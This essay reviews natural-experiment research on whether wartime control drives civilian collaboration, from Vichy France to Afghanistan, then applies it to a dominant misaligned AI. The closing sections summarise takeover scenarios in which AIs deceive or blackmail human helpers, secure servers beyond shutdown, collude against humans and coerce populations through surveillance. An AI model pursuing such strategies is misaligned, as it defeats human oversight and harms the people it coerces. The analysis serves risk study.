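The armistice of June 1940 between France and Germany created a demarcation line across France. The Germans directly governed the north and the Atlantic coast, while Pétain's government at Vichy ruled the southern zone. In places the line split a single commune, the smallest unit of French local government. People who had voted and farmed alike came under different rulers without being asked which they preferred.

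Testing Kalyvas's argument requires a change of ruler that local opinion did not cause, and borders like this one come close to meeting that requirement. But most of the borders researchers have studied date from foreign occupations rather than civil wars, and most of the studies measure something other than help for whoever was in charge.

### Germans on one side of the line, Vichy on the other

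*Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule* (Ferwerda and Miller 2014) compares resistance in municipalities on either side of the line between Vichy and German-occupied France, treating the side each fell on as locally arbitrary. It finds significantly less resistance on the Vichy side and attributes the difference to native rule. On this account, groups given a share of authority under Vichy had less reason to resist, and violent resistance was higher where the groups Vichy excluded were dominant.

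This would count against the idea that the strength of an occupier's control determines how people behave, because the Germans controlled the Vichy side less directly yet met less resistance there. But it wouldn't show that people obeyed Vichy because they liked it, since Vichy had its own police who could have forced them to obey.

One of Ferwerda and Miller's two measures of resistance was a count of sabotage, and saboteurs in occupied France often went for railways. Monteiro and Kocher found that the strategic lines the Germans used for moving troops were far more common on the German side, partly because the Germans had drawn the border to keep them. To see how much this mattered, Kocher and Monteiro split the communes in four departments by whether a double-track railway ran through them. The table gives the average number of acts of sabotage per commune within 10 km of the line, using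 Ferwerda and Miller's own event counts. (The numbers of communes with and without track follow from the published averages and test statistics.)

| | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| Communes with double track | 2.81 (53 communes) | 2.61 (18 communes) |
| Communes without it | 0.12 (106 communes) | 0.09 (131 communes) |
| All communes | 1.02 (159 communes) | 0.40 (149 communes) |

Communes on the German side had about 2.6 times as much sabotage as those on the Vichy side. But a third of them had double-track railways, compared with an eighth on the Vichy side, and communes with double track had far more sabotage in both zones. Among communes with double track, the zones differed by only 0.20 acts, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.86). If the Vichy side had had the same share of communes with double track as the German side, and its sabotage rates in communes with and without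 it had stayed the same, its average would have been 0.93 acts instead of 0.40. Railways can therefore account for about 86 percent of the gap between the zones.

This leaves the original finding with little support, but it doesn't show that Vichy rule made no difference. Only 18 communes on the Vichy side had track, so the difference of 0.20 acts has a margin of error of about 2.3 either way. In Kocher and Monteiro's own counts from before the Allied landings of June 1944, communes with track averaged 0.88 acts on the German side and 0.38 on the Vichy side. Chance could explain that gap too (p = 0.17), or the tracks on the German side may have been more important.

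Ferwerda and Miller's other measure, armed attacks on Germans and their collaborators, supports their argument less. Kocher and Monteiro compared communes that had double track with each other, and did the same for communes that lacked it. Only two of the eight comparisons showed more attacks on the German side, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The study also had very little data from close to the line. When the line crossed a commune, Ferwerda and Miller couldn't tell on which side an event had happened, so they dropped the commune. This removed 106 of the 119 communes whose centres lay within 2.5 km of the line. Losing these communes weakens the study, because the credibility of a regression discontinuity depends on cases right at the border.

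Timing weakened the contrast further. German troops moved into the southern zone in November 1942, and most of the sabotage probably came later still. On the German side, communes with track in the four departments averaged 0.59 acts of sabotage before the Allied landings in Kocher and Monteiro's counts, and 1.81 over the whole period in Ferwerda and Miller's. The two datasets differ somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. If resisters were cutting railways to help an invasion, as Monteiro and Kocher's emphasis on coordination with the Allies suggests, the locations of sabotage partly reflect what the Allies wanted destroyed and so are a poor guide to how villagers felt about their local administration.

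Ferwerda and Miller replied in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*, before Kocher and Monteiro's criticism appeared in print. Kocher and Monteiro list the reply in their published article but maintain their criticism. The railway figures are hard to rebut.

A border can thus be arbitrary with respect to villagers' politics and still divide places that differ in their value as military targets. German planners chose the line with railways in mind, and railways later mattered to saboteurs too, even though the planners may not have known or cared how anyone in a commune had voted.

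*Geographic Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2021) treats such overlaps, together with sorting, as the central threat to border studies. The method in its title removes lasting differences by subtracting the gap that existed before the border mattered. Suppose 30 percent of households on one side and 20 percent on the other helped the rebels before a ceasefire line divided them, and 55 and 25 percent did so afterwards. The gap grew from 10 points to 30, so the estimated effect of the line is 20 points. The method would not have solved the problem in the French study. There was no railway sabotage in 1938, so there was no earlier gap to subtract, and the tracks became a reason for sabotage only once the war had begun.

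### Annexed and occupied Italy

Northern Italy offers another comparison between direct German rule and rule through a local government. When Italy surrendered to the Allies in September 1943, Germany occupied the north and centre of the country and set up a puppet state there under Mussolini, the Italian Social Republic. But Germany governed two areas in the north-east, the Operational Zones, itself. Each had a German governor who reported directly to Hitler, and Germany in effect annexed them. This too was a foreign occupation, although Italian partisans and Fascists were also fighting each other.

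Cannella, Makarin and Pique (2024), in *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation*, compared municipalities just inside the zones with municipalities just outside. Local opinion had little influence on where the border ran. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wanted to extend German territory to the Austrian border of 1860, while others worried about finding enough police and keeping Mussolini's cooperation. The compromise gave Germany the province of Udine, because it had an important mountain pass in its far north, and the province of Belluno, because leaving it out would have opened a gap between the two zones. The southern edges of these provinces became the border.

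Cannella and colleagues checked whether the two sides had already differed. They used the last free elections before Fascism, in 1919 and 1921, and a police register of people the regime considered subversive. They also used surnames on tax declarations to estimate how many Germans and Slavs lived in each place. They found no jump at the border in any of these measures. The border had never been an international frontier, and it was not a front line during the war, so the armies' movements can't explain what happened on either side.

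Nazi forces carried out more violent attacks inside the zones, by 1.4 standard deviations, and deported more people from them to prison camps, by more than 0.75 standard deviations. But partisan activity was no different on the two sides of the zone boundary.

The result fits neither the prediction that tighter German rule would mean fewer partisans, because control deters defection, nor the prediction that it would mean more, because repression drives people to the rebels. Both effects could still have been present if fear and anger roughly cancelled out. The measure records only whether a municipality had a partisan brigade and how far away the nearest one was, so it can't show whether local people fed the partisans or merely put up with them. A brigade might also have chosen its valley for the cover rather than for local support.

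Collaboration with the Germans is even harder to measure. The larger number of deportations might mean that more people inside the zones denounced their neighbours, or that the Germans had more police and searched harder. Police files showing how each arrest began could help separate these explanations.

The Germans also ran military operations on both sides of the border, including in Mussolini's republic. The two sides differed in who ran the courts, the police and the town halls. The study therefore offers some evidence on the form of foreign rule, but rather little on what happens when a village passes from one armed group to its enemy.

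### Under the same ruler again

Other studies measure what people thought or did after the border was gone. By then people on both sides lived under the same ruler, so any difference between them must come from the past. Such studies are useful for examining Kalyvas's last step, the possible shift in preferences after a long occupation, but they cannot show whether people helped a group while it was in charge.

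The natural experiment that concerns a civil war comes from Côte d'Ivoire. The Forces Nouvelles rebels took the north in 2002, and a ceasefire left them ruling it for years. PoliSciData's *Rebel Rule Leaves Lasting Damage to Citizen-State Ties in Côte d’Ivoire* summarises a study by Philip Martin, Giulia Piccolino and Jeremy Speight (2022), who surveyed communities near the ceasefire boundary about seven years after the country was reunified. They treat the boundary's exact location as arbitrary.

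People who had lived under the rebels viewed local government substantially more negatively, felt less bound by civic obligations, and were more willing to condone action outside the law. These differences were larger than those associated with extreme poverty, and they appeared whether or not people shared the rebels' ethnicity.

The researchers offer three explanations for this, none of which requires that the Forces Nouvelles had won people over. People had lost the habit of complying with officials. They had also set up their own local institutions to get by, and the returning state compared badly with these. Finally, the economic recovery they had expected after the war did not come.

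The findings suggest that control changes opinion slowly, if at all. About seven years after the government returned, people in the former rebel area still trusted it less. If living under a ruler steadily increased people's trust in that ruler, the gap should have been narrowing, though a single survey can't show whether it was.

It is still unclear how much of the gap rebel rule caused. The ceasefire line fell where one army managed to stop another, and the attackers may have advanced more easily where people already disliked the government. Families who strongly disliked the rebels also had years to move south, and those who left would be missing from the northern sample. Finally, northerners may have had a low opinion of local government because it was in fact worse there after reunification.

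Voters in Italy showed a similar disaffection over a much longer period. From 1946 to 1987, extremist parties won up to 4.3 percentage points more of the vote in municipalities that had been inside the Operational Zones. The commun
ists' share was 3.7 points higher and the neo-fascists' was 0.8 points higher, a large difference for a party that usually won around 5 percent. The share of the Christian Democrats, who led Italy's governments for most of those years, was 3.7 points lower.

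The German occupiers had fought communists and pushed Italian Fascists aside, so neither gain seems to reflect loyalty to the former ruler. Cannella and colleagues think people had learned to distrust the state. In 1978 Italians voted on whether to repeal a law that gave the government wide powers to suppress dissent, and support for repeal was 3.8 points higher in the former zones. In a 1968 survey, people there trusted politicians less and more often thought officials dishonest, but felt no differently about foreigners.

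The main threat is again that other things may have changed at the same border. Much of it now divides the Veneto from Friuli-Venezia Giulia, which gained special autonomy in 1963, so regional politics could have made the two sides diverge in later decades for reasons unconnected with the war. The effect on the extremist vote was fairly steady over the whole period, so autonomy can't easily account for all of it. But only a handful of provinces meet at this border, and any lasting peculiarity of one of them would be hard to distinguish from an effect of annexation. Cannella and colleagues tried to address this by running the same test on false borders drawn along other provincial boundaries.

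### Two months under the Western Allies

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, American and British troops held about 40 percent of the area that the Allies had already promised to the Soviet Union. They stayed 75 days on average, then handed it over in early July. All of it became part of communist East Germany. In *A Glimpse of Freedom*, Martinez, Jessen and Xu (2022) compared municipalities on either side of the line where the Western and Soviet armies had met.

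The line resulted from hurried decisions that had nothing to do with the people who lived along it. In January the Red Army seemed certain to reach the whole zone first, but bad weather and preparations for taking Berlin delayed it for two months. The Western armies captured a bridge over the Rhine and advanced quickly east. In mid-April their commander, Dwight Eisenhower, decided that taking Berlin would cause too many deaths and stopped his troops at the rivers Elbe and Mulde. Near Chemnitz the line ran a little too far east, apparently because soldiers confused two branches of the Mulde.

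Residents had little warning of the exchange. In Schwerin, British forces announced on 30 June that the Soviets would take over the next day.

In June 1953 East Germans rose against their government in the only large revolt there before 1989. Protests were about 15 percentage points more likely in municipalities that the Western Allies had briefly held, a large difference given that only about 22 percent of municipalities in the sample had protests. Because this evidence measures risky behaviour, it avoids some of the doubts about surveys.

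The strength of government control in 1953 does not seem to explain it. Martinez and colleagues found no lasting difference in the number of arrests or of informants for the Stasi, the secret police. They think that people on the western side could compare the new regime with the better-run and better-behaved occupation they had seen. The Soviets quickly replaced the mayors the Allies had appointed, and in a survey of the area more than seventy years later, most respondents said that government had got worse after the handover. Very few respondents can have been adults in 1945, and everyone knew by the time of the survey how East Germany had turned out.

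The brief occupation also changed several things at once. Villages just east of the line met the Red Army as a conquering force in the last days of fighting, while villages just west of it met the same army two months later, after the war had ended. Memories of that first arrival might have kept people in the eastern villages at home in 1953. The effect would then be due more to fear east of the line than to a brief experience of freedom west of it.

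Migration is a common concern in such studies, with good reason. Martinez and colleagues cite research on Austria, where the Danube separated American from Soviet troops. Nazis fled across the river to the American side, and right-wing parties later did better in the places that took them in. Comparing the two banks without accounting for this could wrongly suggest that American occupation made people more right-wing. In Germany, civilians also tried to flee west, but the Allies tightly controlled the crossings, and the 1946 census shows no sign that migration caused the later difference in protests.

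The case supports only part of Kalyvas's claim about preferences. People who had been much alike in April 1945 behaved differently eight years later, which fits his general point that wartime events create political preferences. But he expected preferences to follow long control, and here about eight years under the Soviets and their allies had not erased the effect of two months under a different occupier. The Soviets reached Berlin before the Western powers, but the city's 1946 election results show no attachment to them, so people did not simply side with whichever army came first.

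### Bombing, two commands and a handover

Wars where foreign troops back a government against insurgents offer another kind of natural experiment, in which the ruler officially stays the same but the force that enforces its rule changes.

Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used the rounding of scores in the Hamlet Evaluation System. A computer gave each South Vietnamese hamlet a decimal score and rounded it to a whole grade, which American planners considered when choosing where to bomb. A hamlet that scored 2.49 could therefore get a worse grade than one that scored 2.51, and attract more bombs, although the two were practically equally secure. Villagers had never heard of the rounding threshold, so they could hardly have arranged to fall on one side of it.

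Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the Vietcong's military and political activity, weakened local government, and reduced people's involvement in non-communist civic life. Some other effect of the bombing therefore outweighed the military damage to the guerrillas, which by itself should have helped the government.

Anger is the obvious explanation, but bombs also kill officials and drive them out, and a hamlet without a working administration is easier for guerrillas to run. Kalyvas himself expects indiscriminate violence to backfire largely regardless of sympathy, because people gain nothing by obeying an army that may bomb them anyway.

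This experiment uses a measure of control, but it isolates the effect of violence rather than of control itself. Hamlets just above and just below the threshold start out under almost the same degree of control but then suffer different amounts of violence, and any resulting change in who runs them is due to that violence. The main threat is that a worse grade might also have changed other decisions, such as where to send troops or aid, in which case bombing would not account for the whole difference. Some of the outcomes also came from the HES, so seeing a hamlet bombed could have biased an adviser's later answers about it.

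Dell and Querubin's other comparison uses a boundary between military regions. North of it, the US Marines put more effort into protecting villages and working with their residents, while south of it the US Army relied more on overwhelming firepower. Near the boundary, insurgents attacked more on the Army's side, and people there had worse opinions of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. Martinez and colleagues count the study among those showing that a hearts-and-minds strategy wins over civilians better than firepower does.

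That reading seems fair, though the Marines and the Army differed in more than strategy. They recruited and trained their men differently, and the South Vietnamese army also had a separate commander in each region. Both American forces were fighting for the same government, so the comparison is between two ways of holding territory and can't show what happens when the other side takes it. It is relevant to the claim that opinion affects control, since the approach that people liked better also met fewer attacks, but either could have caused the other.

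In Afghanistan, the natural experiment comes from a change over time rather than a boundary. From 2011 to 2014, NATO's mission handed responsibility for security to Afghan forces in stages, district by district, and later withdrew its own troops. *Security Transitions* (Thiemo Fetzer et al., 2021) compares districts that had gone through each stage with districts that had not yet done so, using declassified records of attacks and surveys of how safe people felt.

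Insurgent violence fell sharply when Afghan forces took formal responsibility for security, then surged after the foreign troops physically left. Fetzer and his co-authors argue that the Taliban held back at first so that the withdrawal would go ahead, then took advantage of it.

If this account is right, the Taliban were waiting during the quiet period after the handover, and villagers may have done nothing new. The fall in violence might still have looked like villagers informing more readily to soldiers from their own country, so attacks can be a misleading sign of civilian help.

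The order of the handover was not random, because commanders had good reason to start with calmer districts. Fetzer and his co-authors used an instrument to address this. But everyone knew that the foreigners were leaving, so people in districts still awaiting the handover could already have begun to hedge. The estimates therefore mix the effect of losing military strength with the effect of expecting to lose it. The handover also left the same government officially in charge, with a weaker army behind it. Some districts presumably moved towards the Taliban afterwards, but the study compares stages of the withdrawal rather than districts that did and didn't change hands.

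### Newer work and the missing experiment

Most recent research still studies the lasting effects of rebel rule. *From People's War to People's Rule* (Bhusal, Callen and colleagues, 2026) examines the link between rebel governance and inclusive democracy, much as Liu's study of Zimbabwe followed the political effects of rebel control for decades. But how well a democracy works later is weak evidence of whom civilians helped during the war.

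The border between rebel and government territory in Côte d'Ivoire was the right kind for the missing experiment, but a survey taken seven years after reunification was too late to show whom people helped during the war. The best place for a wartime study would be along a ceasefire line that diplomats drew in a hurry, as long as the line did not leave all the railways or other things the fighters wanted on one side.

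| Where | Setting | What differed | While it lasted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Foreign occupation | German or Vichy administration | Less sabotage under Vichy, mostly explained by railways | Not studied |
| Northern Italy | Foreign occupation | German annexation or a puppet state | More repression, no difference in partisan activity | Extremist vote up to 4.3 points higher |
| East Germany | Foreign occupation | About 75 days of Western rule before Soviet rule | Not studied | Protests in 1953 about 15 points more likely |
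| Côte d'Ivoire | Civil war | Rebel or government rule | Not studied | More negative views of local government after about seven years |
| Vietnam, rounding thresholds | Civil war with foreign troops | Amount of bombing | More Vietcong activity, weaker local government | Not studied |
| Vietnam, command boundary | Civil war with foreign troops | Firepower or village protection | More attacks and worse opinions where firepower dominated | Not studied |
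| Afghanistan | Civil war with foreign troops | Stage of the security handover | Fewer attacks after the formal transfer, more after troops left | Not studied |

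## Predicting how people would respond to a dominant AI

Researchers have not observed people choosing sides under a dominant misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and can overpower anyone who tries to stop it. Research on civil wars can offer only an analogy, but the same question about cause applies. People might help such an AI because it already had power over them, or it might gain power because some people had helped it.

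### Human helpers in takeover scenarios

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities worked together to overthrow humanity. They would need a place to run where nobody could switch them off. Human allies could provide one by renting servers and buying property, and the authorities might not notice because the property would officially belong to people. The AIs could win these allies by deceiving or blackmailing them. They could also honestly say that they would probably end up in charge, and promise to treat their helpers better when they did.

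Here collaboration comes before control, as in Berman and Matanock's model of tips, but sympathy plays little part. A blackmailed helper acts out of fear, and one who accepts the AI's promise backs the side they expect to win. Kalyvas lists both motives among the ways control produces collaboration, but this AI only has to look likely to take control. The promise works only on people who trust the AI to keep it. Karnofsky doesn't treat human allies as essential, noting that an AI might rent servers by posing as an ordinary customer.

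*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) gives existing grievances a larger role. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. He had gained allies who resented Aztec rule, and the city of Tlaxcala was already considering rebellion. Other cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, tried to stay neutral, or joined him and later left. Earlier preferences thus helped create Spanish control, although the allies presumably wanted the Aztecs gone more than they wanted Spanish rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies.

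In Peru, obedience came after a seizure of power. Francisco Pizarro, with 168 soldiers, took the Inca emperor hostage and for months gave people orders through him, though at first he did not control the countryside. When a later emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled and failed to retake the capital, his followers' loyalty declined. An AI that controlled a president or a chief executive might get obedience in a similar way, and Karnofsky suggests that AIs could threaten such people.

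Kokotajlo imagines a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, which ends with the advisers as the real rulers. He says he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI. When a reader objected that disease explained the Spanish victories, he replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had fled Tenochtitlan, and that it struck his allies too. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that further reading had not changed his overall opinion. But a few famous conquests can't show how often a small force finds local allies and still loses.

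The more recent *AI-enabled coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, is about people who use AI to seize power, rather than an AI that seizes it for itself. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, but Forethought argues that advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. Control would then need little collaboration from anyone outside the small group in charge, so neither the hearts-and-minds view nor its rival would explain how the group took over.

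Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, gives a reason why people might sympathise with an AI before it had any power over them. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, and tentatively concludes that a human takeover could plausibly be worse than an AI takeover. He regards AI takeover as a serious risk and doesn't urge anyone to assist one, but someone who accepted his argument and had to choose between an AI and a human dictator might side with the AI. Someone who had grown attached to a chatbot might do the same without any argument.

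### Three forecasts

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people before an AI has any power, and 50 of them say they would welcome its rule. If control causes collaboration, the poll answers predict little about who will help the AI. Hardly anyone would help until the AI was visibly dominant. People would then help at similar rates whatever they had told the pollster, and they would stop if the AI lost its power.

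If sympathy comes first, the early helpers come from among the 50, and their help may make the AI dominant. Its dominance then mainly makes it safer for the rest of the 50 to help. In a mixed account, which is close to Kalyvas's fuller hypothesis, a committed few help early and a cautious majority follows later. The invented numbers below illustrate all three accounts.

| Account | Helpers before the AI has power | Helpers while it dominates | Helpers after it loses power |
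|---|---|---|---|
| Control first | None | 35 of the 50 and 665 of the other 950 | None |
| Sympathy first | 25 of the 50 | 45 of the 50 | 25 of the 50 |
| Mixed | 10 of the 50 and 5 of the other 950 | 45 of the 50 and 665 of the other 950 | 10 of the 50 and 5 of the other 950 |

In the mixed case, someone who told the pollster they would welcome the AI's rule is 38 times as likely as anyone else to help early, but only about 1.3 times as likely to help once it dominates. The poll is therefore good for predicting who helps first but poor for predicting how many people eventually help. The last column assumes that the AI's rule was short. After decades of rule, some of the 665 might go on helping out of conviction.

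People who expect the AI to win may help it before it does, so early help doesn't prove sympathy. Some Soviet citizens who had collaborated with the Germans, for example, joined the partisans before the Red Army reached them. Helping an AI that looked likely to lose would be better evidence of sympathy. People who agitated against Vichy in 1940 and 1941, for instance, backed what seemed to be the losing side.

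### What people say about giving AI authority

The number of people who seem willing to hand authority to an AI depends heavily on the question. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), a survey of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, 41 percent supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most policy decisions, while 49 percent were opposed. Thirty-five percent supported giving an AI control of the world's largest militaries, but that proposal included the aim of reducing deaths from war. The Heartland Institute sponsored the survey and presented the results as a warning.

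Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports much less enthusiasm among 5,154 American adults surveyed in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Respondents were older on average than Rasmussen's and were judging particular decisions that could affect them. They could also choose to have AI assist a human, as about a third did for hiring.

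In a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 percent chose an AI deciding on their behalf. Half chose an AI that would help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them. The participants were online volunteers, and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. Even the 3.7 percent may be too high, because some participants may have answered carelessly. If one in ten had clicked at random among four options, for example, 2.5 percent of all participants would have chosen the AI by chance.

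Two of the project's publications seem to give conflicting figures for 2025. *Democracy and AI* (2025), its review of that year, reports that 58 percent thought AI could make better decisions than their local representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37 percent for a similar question and reports that 58 percent trusted chatbots more than elected representatives. The 37 percent figure seems more likely, since the later survey found almost the same. The review also reports that 28 percent thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Of these questions, this one comes closest to asking about an AI that acts without permission, but it still assumes that the outcome would be better.

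YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Only 23 percent said a great deal or a fair amount.

None of these surveys asked people whether they would help a misaligned AI seize power. Most of the questions describe a useful system that receives its authority openly, and the people answering them were not in danger. Under threat, people might obey an AI even if they had opposed AI rule, or hide from it even if they had liked the idea. Once an AI dominated, new polls would be unreliable too, because people would misstate their real preferences under pressure.

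Even where nobody faces a threat, people can approve of something in a survey and do little to support it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of respondents would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. Yet AI candidates in several countries have drawn press coverage but few votes. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell from one election to the next, to only 516 votes in 2022. Voters may have seen the candidacy as a stunt, so the result doesn't show how they would treat a capable system.

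Attitudes to AI also change too quickly to reliably show people's earlier sympathies. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. The overall figure stayed at 46 percent, so it did not show this reversal.

If an AI needs only a few helpers, a poll is also likely to miss the people who matter most. If one American adult in 100,000 would willingly help it, it would have more than 2,600 willing helpers. A survey the size of YouGov's would have about a 1 percent chance of including even one of them.

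Dislike of existing rulers may be a better predictor of who would help a dominant AI than liking for AI. Tlaxcala didn't need to admire Spain to help Cortés. The Heartland Institute attributes its results to young people's disillusionment with institutions, and in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, nearly half said a main barrier to taking part in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. But many people who feel that way would never help an AI overthrow anyone.

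### Changing minds before taking power

An AI might also create sympathy before it controlled anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted June 2026, since revised) reports four experiments on how well current systems persuade people. In total, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers assigned the persuader at random and did not say whether it was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

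Across the first two experiments, the AIs shifted opinion by about 14 points more than the non-political chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by about 8 points, although they had chosen the issues, researched them for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching that let them practise against the AI did not significantly improve their results. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI can supply, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

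The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In a September 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AIs' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

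Opinions that fade within months would be a weak basis for lasting rule. But an early helper may have to do only one task that takes an afternoon, such as renting a server, so an AI could approach people just before it needed them. It could also talk to the same people every day, though Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the change in opinion or add to it.

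These experiments were very different from a takeover. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, and giving away a few pence put nobody in danger. The persuaders neither argued that an AI should rule nor asked for help that could send someone to prison. An AI arguing for its own power would have an obvious interest in the outcome, which might make people suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, but a label only identifies the writer, and readers may care more about what the writer stands to gain.

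If an AI could persuade people on this scale, sympathy would still come before control, but the AI could create that sympathy instead of having to take prewar preferences as given. A poll taken a year earlier would miss it, though one taken the day before might detect it. The AI's ability would also be a confounder, because a more capable system would probably be better at both winning sympathisers and breaking into computers. The AIs with the most sympathisers would then tend to gain power even if the sympathisers had contributed nothing.

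### An AI without soldiers, informers or rivals

An AI might rule a place without any armed presence there. It might watch the inhabitants through phones and cameras, and punish them by cutting off their electricity or bank accounts. Karnofsky suggests that it might also operate drones and robots. If it had none of these and depended on people to carry out its threats, it would have to recruit some helpers by persuasion, payment or blackmail before it could coerce anyone else in person.

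An AI might also need fewer informers, because a system that could read most messages might identify its opponents without tips from civilians. Good enough surveillance might deter even people who strongly sympathised with a rival from helping it. The AI would also have enough copies of itself to read the messages. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

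In the two-equation model, *b* is the effect of collaboration on control. If an AI needed nobody's help, *b* would be zero and the slope would equal *a*, the true effect of control on collaboration. A simple correlation would then be enough to estimate that effect, provided nothing else, such as internet access, affected both control and collaboration. People would also lose their bargaining power. The rebels in Rubin's account had reason to offer well-organised villages something in return for their help, but such an AI would not.

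The analogy with civil war works best if the AI has rivals. Several governments or companies might control their own powerful systems, and one might protect people who defected. Karnofsky considers this balance of power but doubts it would help, because AIs on different sides might coordinate against humans.

If a dominant AI had no rivals left, people could hide, disobey or work slowly, but they would have nobody to defect to. The Asháninka captives who escaped from Shining Path in 1993 had somewhere to go, and the army and militias were advancing. Under such an AI, people who hated it and people who had come to believe in it might behave alike for as long as it ruled.
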